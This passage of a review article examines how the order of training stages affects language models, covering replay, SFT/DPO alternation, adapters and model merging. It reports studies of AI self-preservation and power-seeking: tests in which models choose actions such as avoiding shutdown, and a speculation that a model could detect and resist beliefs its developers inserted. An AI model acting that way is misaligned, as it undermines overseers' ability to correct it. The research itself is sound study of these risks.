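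The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action served the AI's own position, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining power. Before post-training, the model with ordinary data chose the misaligned action in 45% of cases, the filtered model in 31%, the model with bad examples in 51%, and the model with good examples in 9%. Tice and colleagues had generated the documents from the scenarios in this test, which could have made the test too easy. On 1,503 other questions, for which they wrote no documents, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action in 6% of cases, compared with 40% for the model with ordinary data. The bad examples made no difference on those questions.

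All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary data. The advantage from pretraining remained after 2.15 million SFT conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Post-training did not add to it, and in some tests it made the model with good examples slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety data, which covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, but not power-seeking by an AI.

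The model that had seen the bad examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action less often after post-training than the model pretrained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of behaviour it has already learned to represent. When they added the same examples only near the end of pretraining, however, the increase in misaligned choices lasted through post-training.

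In a separate comparison of timing, good examples worked whether they ran throughout pretraining or only in a short stage at its end. The misaligned rates after post-training were 13.2% and 15.2%, respectively. The short stage used about a tenth as much synthetic text, only about 0.09% of everything the model had seen. Lu and colleagues' protection had become weak and uncertain at that share, so the share needed for a lasting effect must depend on the behaviour and the test.

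Capability scores were an average of 2 to 4 percentage points lower across seven benchmarks. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, because pretraining one took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and they did not test reinforcement learning. The scenarios offered only two written options, so the scenario scores reflect which option a model picks, not what it would do with real tools.

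### How early exposure could protect a later skill

A hidden difference can also affect ordinary subject knowledge. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million parameters in three stages, first on general web text, then on text containing music notation, then on chemistry. They varied how much of the music data they also mixed into the web text, from none to all of it, and ran the music stage until the model stopped improving.

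Just after the music stage, every model had nearly the same loss on music. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it. This held for three sizes of music dataset, and models with 1 billion parameters showed similar gains. When models saw the music data only once in total, split between pretraining and the music stage, moving more of it into pretraining made them worse at music at first but better after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the extremes. But they also describe retention as improving as more data moved into pretraining, so an intermediate split looks like a compromise between music performance before and after the chemistry stage.

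Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network. The strength of one feature in such a network is a product of two weights, w₁w₂. If the task needs a strength of β, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − β)², and the gradient for w₁ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (w_1 w_2 - \beta)\, w_2$$

If both weights are zero when the music stage starts, both gradients are zero and the network can never learn the feature. If early exposure has raised each weight to 0.1 and β is 1, each gradient is −0.099, and training strengthens the feature. A network without music features has to reduce its music loss by changing features that web text and chemistry also use, and the chemistry stage then overwrites those changes. A network with separate music features keeps them, because chemistry text never activates those features.

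This is a clear but idealised case of earlier training limiting what later training can teach. Weights in a real network are rarely exactly zero, so a missing feature would probably be slow to learn rather than impossible. The experiments measured loss and did not look for separate music features inside the models.

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) found immediate gains from mixing specialist text into pretraining. They added 300 million tokens of it to the pretraining of 1-billion-parameter models, repeated it up to about 33 times, and then fine-tuned the models on the same text. Loss on the specialist subject ended 0.8% to 2.0% lower than without early mixing, and the models forgot less of their general knowledge. The gains may have been immediate because the text was repeated more, since Feng and colleagues allowed at most one pass during pretraining.

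Early mixing stopped helping when the dataset was small. With only 30 million tokens of music, a model that saw the music only in the last 20 billion of 200 billion pretraining tokens did better than one that saw it from the start, because the second model saw the music so many times that it overfitted. The best time to introduce data therefore depends on the amount of distinct data, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies of timing. Tice and colleagues had billions of tokens of synthetic documents, so repetition was much less of a problem.

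### Questions before documents

Developers usually teach a model new facts by training it on documents and then on question-answer pairs. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, put the question-answer pairs first. They thought a model would store facts in a more useful way if it had already learned how people ask for them.

The experiments used Wikipedia articles about 2023 films, which the Llama-2 models had mostly not seen. The test covered 256 new articles, and another 1,720 film articles came with practice questions. The table shows the percentage of questions about the new articles that each model answered exactly, without seeing the articles during the test.

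| Training order | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| New articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles → practice questions (standard) | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions → new articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Practice questions → their articles → new articles | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Practice questions mixed with their articles → new articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |

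An extra round of practice questions at the start raised the last result on the smaller model to 48.1, which is 17.8 points above the standard recipe. Jiang and colleagues emphasise this gain, but it is not an order gap, because the new recipe also mixed practice questions with their articles and made three passes over the questions instead of one. With a single pass, the mixed recipe scored 33.3 on the smaller model, only 3 points above the standard.

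The closest test of order used only the practice questions and the new articles. The smaller model scored 28.6 when trained on the questions first and 27.1 when trained on them last. With about 1,260 test questions, this 1.5-point gap is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The comparison also left out the larger model, which gained more from training on the questions first.

Order mattered more within the mixed stage. The model scored 38.2 when each practice question appeared three times in a row just before its article, and 27.2 when the question came just after. Spreading the repeats across three passes raised these scores to 45.9 and 43.2, narrowing the gap. Mixing helped partly because it prevented forgetting. After the model trained on the practice articles alone, its accuracy on the practice questions fell from almost perfect to 30%.

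The benefit also carried over to other subjects. Models that practised on articles outside film did much better on the film questions than standard models that had trained on the same material. For the smaller model, the scores were 36.9 and 23.6.

Two later papers are relevant, though neither repeats the swap. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which adding questions during pretraining, but not during instruction tuning, helped a model remember other facts. Putting instructions first also has a drawback. *DKL* (2026) reports that training an instruction-tuned model on new documents makes it worse at following instructions, so the developer usually has to repeat the instruction tuning. *DKL* instead trains the base model on the documents while using the instruction-tuned model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token.

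### Reading a fact's training stage from activations

A model can encode when it learned something even when its answers don't reveal it. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in sequence. The datasets contained questions and answers about famous people, with their names replaced by random strings so that they would be new to the model. Each person appeared in only one dataset.

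After all six stages, the researchers asked the model what each name meant and recorded its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while reading. When they averaged the activations for each dataset and projected the six averages onto a plane, the points lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could tell names from the first stage from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even on names it had not trained on. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart. When the model had trained on all six datasets shuffled together from the start, the probe did no better than chance.

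The position on the line mostly reflected how recently the model had trained on the data. Training on an old dataset again moved its average position to the recent end, and training longer on one dataset also moved it that way. But recency does not explain everything, because the probe still separated the first dataset from the last with about 63% accuracy (guessing gives 50%) after 30 more passes over all six datasets shuffled together, which made them equally recent. By contrast, the trace of order that Sweeney read from the difference between two models' weights had mostly faded after 16 further updates.

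Higher confidence about recent material can account for only part of the signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested confidence as an explanation by choosing examples from a two-stage model so that early and late names matched on several measures of confidence and activation size. The probes still performed well above chance at most positions in the text.

The model can also be trained to use this information. The researchers fine-tuned a model that had learned two datasets in sequence to report which stage a name came from, and it was right 79.8% of the time on names left out of this training. They speculate that a model could use such a signal to recognise beliefs a developer had recently inserted, and perhaps to resist them. Their experiments do not show a model using the signal without being trained to report the stage, and the signal was much weaker for individual facts. When every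 person appeared in both stages but with different questions, probes identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and shuffled training then erased that signal completely.

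## How can the effect of order be reduced?

Keeping some old data in every later stage, known as replay, is the best-tested way to make order matter less. In one experiment, changing the task order shifted the average score by at most 3 points with replay methods, but by up to 12 with plain sequential training. Mixing all the data removes the sequence, but the developer must have all of it at once. Alternating between objectives, separating parameters and merging models can also help, though few experiments have tested them in more than one order.

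### Five methods in six task orders

*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on T5, an older language model, using three orders of four text-classification tasks and three orders of 15 tasks. Each cell lists the final average accuracy for each of the three orders, and the gap is the difference between the best and the worst.

| Method | Four tasks | Gap | 15 tasks | Gap |
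|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, all weights | 18.9, 24.9, 41.7 | 22.8 | 7.4, 7.3, 7.4 | 0.1 |
| Sequential, one LoRA adapter | 39.5, 31.9, 46.6 | 14.7 | 4.9, 3.5, 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Orthogonal adapters (O-LoRA) | 74.9, 75.3, 75.9 | 1.0 | 70.0, 65.5, 70.5 | 5.0 |
| Replay of randomly stored examples | 76.8, 77.7, 76.5 | 1.2 | 69.6, 69.4, 68.3 | 1.3 |
| Repeated merging (AimMerging) | 71.2, 72.4, 70.9 | 1.5 | 74.1, 73.5, 73.7 | 0.6 |
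| All tasks mixed | 80.0 | – | 76.3 | – |

Hazard and colleagues took the sequential, O-LoRA and mixed results from an earlier paper and ran the merging method with different training settings, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

A small gap between task orders is only useful if the final accuracy is also high. Sequential training of all the weights had the smallest gap in the table but one of the worst results. After 15 tasks it scored about 7% in every order, because the model had forgotten nearly everything.

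### Training on everything at once

Shuffling all the tasks into one dataset removes the need to choose a task order. *TRACE* compared this joint training on five models with sequential fine-tuning in a single order, which began with mathematics. Joint training's average score was 2.9 to 8.9 points higher on four models and 0.3 points lower on the fifth. A better order might have closed some of the gap. In *Omni-Thinker*, the best order beat mixing the tasks on all four subjects.

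Mixing can also make tasks interfere with each other. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested four ways of combining mathematics, code and general conversation on the original LLaMA models. The mathematics and code scores are the percentage of correct answers, and another language model graded the conversations out of 10.

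| Training | 7B: mathematics | 7B: code | 7B: conversation | 33B: mathematics | 33B: code | 33B: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Code → mathematics → conversation | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Code and mathematics mixed → conversation | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
| The same two stages, with 1/256 of the code and mathematics data repeated in the second | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

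On the 33-billion-parameter model, mixing gave the best mathematics score but the worst scores for code and conversation. The last row describes Dong and colleagues' own method, which keeps a very small share of the old data in the final stage. It nearly matched mixing on mathematics and avoided the losses in code and conversation. Larger shares, up to a quarter, helped mathematics and code but hurt conversation. Dong and colleagues always put conversation last because they considered it the most important ability, so the experiment does not measure an order gap.

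Joint training is impossible once the old data are gone, and it requires much more computation when tasks keep arriving. If a developer retrains on everything each time one of ten equally large tasks arrives, the model goes through 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 tasks' worth of training, compared with 10 for sequential fine-tuning.

### How much replay is enough?

Replay mixes a share ρ of old data into each new stage. The earlier one-parameter example shows what this does to the order gap. Task A is best at x = 1 and task B at x = −1. If a share ρ of the second stage comes from the first task, long training on A and then B ends where the two pulls balance, at x = 2ρ − 1. The reverse order ends at 1 − 2ρ, so

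$$\text{order gap in } x = 2 - 4\rho$$

With 10% replay, the gap shrinks only from 2 to 1.6, and removing it takes 50% replay. This is a hard case because no value of x suits both tasks. If some setting of the parameters fits both tasks perfectly, it also minimizes the loss on any mixture of them, so even a small share of old data can eventually bring the loss on both tasks to its minimum, whichever task comes first. How much replay a developer needs therefore depends on how much the tasks conflict.

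Hazard and colleagues found that how often the model replayed stored examples affected accuracy more than how many were stored. They tested this on the 15-task sequence, averaging three runs in each of three orders. With 300 random examples stored, accuracy was 73.4 when the model saw one replayed example for every two new ones, 72.3 at one for every four, 69.1 at one for every eight and 66.6 at one for every 16. With the rate fixed at one for every four, accuracy was 71.5 with 150 stored examples and 73.0 with 1,500.

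Replaying more old data also had diminishing returns in other experiments. In *MSSR* (2026), retention kept rising with the number of stored examples, but the gains shrank beyond 2,048. In *CL²GEC* (2025), a benchmark for correcting Chinese grammar, most scores peaked when 2% or 5% of the old data was replayed and were lower at 10%.

The most direct test of replay against task order is in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on the eight tasks of the older TRACE benchmark, with only 50 examples per task and five seeds. Accuracy is averaged over the five classification tasks.

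| Method | 0.5B: final accuracy | 0.5B: backward transfer | 7B: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no replay | 26.4 | −13.4 | 58.4 |
| 10% replay | 40.6 | −2.9 | 63.8 |
| 50% replay | 45.1 | +2.5 | 65.6 |

On both models, 10% replay gave about three-quarters of the benefit of 50% replay. Part of that benefit may come from extra data, because the buffer held 100 examples of each finished task, twice as many as the model had originally trained on.

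Meng and colleagues then tested the benchmark's usual task order, an order planned so that helpful tasks came before the tasks they helped, its reverse, and arbitrary reshuffles. The scores of replay methods changed by at most 3 points, about as much as the standard deviation between seeds. On the smaller model, methods without replay gained 5 to 9 points from the planned order, and one arbitrary reshuffle raised the score of plain sequential training by 12 points. The size of these changes depended mainly on which tasks came last. The 7-billion-parameter model forgot little even without replay, and reordering changed its scores by less than 4 points.

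Each replayed example either takes the place of a new one or adds to the training time. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's losses to set the share of replayed examples during continued pretraining on legal or German text. The method scores an old example by how much its loss has risen since training began, and a new one by how far its loss is above that of a model already trained on the new text. It then fills each batch with the highest-scoring examples, old or new. Batches are almost all new text at first, because nothing has been forgotten yet, and old text enters as forgetting appears.

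On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way learned the new material as well as one trained with a fixed 10% of replay. Its loss on old text rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 under fixed replay, and its scores on ability tests fell by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 6.7. In the German run, the method used about 24% replay overall. Thede and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also adapted each model to a single new domain, so they did not test order.

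### Replay without the old data

A language model can generate its own replay data, meaning examples of earlier tasks that are mixed into later training. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 2 million parameters on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, in that order. With ordinary training, accuracy on each old task collapsed. When the network generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new stage and trained on them along with the new task, it forgot nothing.

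One study fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write code in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and generated replay texts from only the marker that opens a document. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions for these texts almost eliminated forgetting on knowledge tests. The same penalty worked with another model's pretraining data. But training on that data as ordinary text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn a second new kind of text. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that approximate replay with a penalty on changes in the model's predictions cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average, while the model learned the new task equally well.

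Replay cannot help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained one small model on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then trained both models on Spanish. The first learned Spanish without losing English, but the second could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, however strong the penalty.

In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep old prompts but replace the stored answers with the model's own best ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, they report a backward transfer of −13.9 without replay, −4.3 with 1% ordinary replay and −2.3 with 1% of the model's own answers. These figures need an independent check because 16 of the 24 task scores for the first three methods on Qwen3-8B are exactly 0.40 above those for Qwen2.5-7B, which is very unlikely for two different models. All the runs used the benchmark's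 fixed task order.

### Alternating SFT and DPO

SFT and DPO data have different formats, so a developer cannot simply shuffle them into one dataset. Computing both losses at every step is possible but takes more memory and time. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, alternate between them. Their first algorithm, ALRIGHT, works as follows:

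1. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 for DPO.
2. At each step, pick DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise.
3. Take one gradient step on a batch for the chosen method, and repeat.

On average, this follows the gradient of λ times the DPO loss plus (1 − λ) times the SFT loss. Neither method runs for a long uninterrupted block that could overwrite the other's effects. In the one-parameter example, alternating single steps ended at about ±0.05, compared with ±0.77 for two blocks of 20 steps.

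The second algorithm, MAXRIGHT, chooses which objective to train on by measurement instead of at random. It calculates how far each loss is above the best value that training on that objective alone can reach, multiplies the two distances by λ and 1 − λ, and trains on the objective with the larger result. To save memory, it makes the full comparison only every ten steps. When Fernando and colleagues increased the interval to 1,000 steps, the model swung between the objectives, much as it does in sequential training.

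They also proved that for some datasets, sequential training stays a fixed distance from the best compromise however long it runs, while ALRIGHT's distance shrinks towards zero. The proof covers a simplified model with fixed features and does not show how common such datasets are.

In the next table, the win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo preferred the model's answer to the one in the preference dataset. MMLU is a general-knowledge test. For each test, the three columns show the results when DPO made up a quarter, half or three-quarters of Llama-3-8B's training.

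| Method | Win rate: ¼ | ½ | ¾ | MMLU: ¼ | ½ | ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Both losses at every step | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |

All three joint methods beat sequential training on win rate by at least 18 points, but the differences on MMLU were small and inconsistent. Computing both losses at every step took up to 58% longer than sequential training, but the alternating methods added very little time.

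Fernando and colleagues plotted the SFT and DPO losses against each other for Pythia-1B. As λ varied, ALRIGHT's models spread out evenly along a trade-off curve on which no model was better than another at both objectives. Models trained with DPO first and SFT second stayed close to the SFT end of the curve, even with five passes of DPO and one of SFT. Fernando and colleagues also ran SFT first, but with a different reference model for DPO, so comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of order.

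Alternation needs both datasets at the same time, and MAXRIGHT also needs a separate run on each objective to estimate its best loss. Alternation is harder to apply to RLVR, which gives no signal until the model sometimes succeeds. Fu and colleagues combined SFT and RLVR in a single stage, but *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) still lists how to schedule and interleave SFT and reinforcement learning as an open question.

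### Giving each task its own parameters

Training one adapter per task from the same frozen model removes the order effect, as in Yi and colleagues' PureLoRA, but the system then has to choose the right adapter for each question.

O-LoRA avoids that choice by training a new adapter for each task, with a penalty that keeps it perpendicular to the older ones, and then merging it into the main weights. The separation is only partial because every merged adapter acts on every input. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, and the first task's adapter responds only to the first coordinate and the second task's adapter only to the second. A first-task input of (1, 0) does not activate the second adapter, but an input of (1, 0.5) does, so training on the second task can still change the model's answers on the first.

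O-LoRA's results vary between experiments. In Hazard and colleagues' table, its order gap was 1.0 for four tasks and 5.0 for 15 tasks. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, it did better than plain sequential training on the 7-billion-parameter model, 61.7 to 58.4, but worse on the smaller model, 23.3 to 26.4. GainLoRA, which keeps a separate branch for each task and learns when to use it, scored 37.4 on the smaller model, below 10% replay. SafeAnchor, which keeps updates away from directions that matter for safety, is one of the few such methods with results for every order of its tasks.

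These methods suit a developer who can't keep old data, for example for privacy reasons. They use more storage than replay if the adapters stay separate. Meng and colleagues estimate that the adapters for 15 tasks take about 130 megabytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the stored examples.

### Merging models trained separately

A developer can also fine-tune a copy of the same starting model on each task and average the copies. If δᵢ is the change in the weights that task i produces, the merged model is

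$$\theta_{merged} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

A plain average of separately trained models has no order gap, because a sum is the same in any order. In the one-parameter example, the separate models end at 1 and −1, so their average is 0. The average loss over both tasks is then 0.5, half the average loss after long training on the tasks in either order.

Averaging the weights of separately trained models reduces the effect of order but weakens the changes each one learned. If two tasks need changes to different parameters, sequential training can make both in full, while averaging halves each one. Adding the changes without dividing by the number of tasks keeps them at full size, but it overshoots when several tasks make the same change. Merging also prevents one stage from building on another, so it can't replace SFT that prepares a model for RLVR.

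Most recent experiments test methods that still train on tasks in sequence. AimMerging merges models repeatedly during sequential training and uses stored old examples to decide when. In Hazard and colleagues' table, its scores differed between task orders by only 1.5 and 0.6. Its average on 15 tasks was 73.7, compared with 4.2 for one LoRA adapter trained in sequence. Replaying the examples that were hardest for the model to predict scored 77.3 with the same settings as AimMerging. MagMaX, which also merges models saved along a sequence, beat plain SFT in both of the orders that Guo and colleagues tested on Qwen. Thede and colleagues averaged the adapted model with the original one, so there was no second task to reorder. The averaged models learned the new domain better than replay on demand only when they also forgot much more.

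None of these results shows how much less accurate a plain average of separately trained specialists is than models trained sequentially in several orders. Some developers, such as those of Solar Open 2, also train specialists in parallel but combine them by on-policy distillation instead, which requires further training.

### What a paper or model report should state

Meng and colleagues argue that a benchmark should state whether its task order is customary, arbitrary or optimised. That matters because a method tested only in its best order looks better than it is, and a baseline tested only in a poor one looks worse. A reader can judge the effect of order if a paper or model report also gives:

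- the full sequence, with the data, method, learning rate and number of steps for each stage, and whether the optimizer's running averages carried over to the next stage;
- the share of old data in each stage, and the reference model for each DPO stage;
- the score on every task after every stage, since LLaVA's stable average hid changes of almost 30 points on single tasks;
- the number of orders and seeds, with the same orders for the baselines and the worst result as well as the mean;
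- any orders the developers tried and dropped, with their scores.

The last item would take the least extra work, because the developers have already trained those models. If researchers can test only three orders, it makes sense to end each with a different task, because the last task usually has the largest effect.
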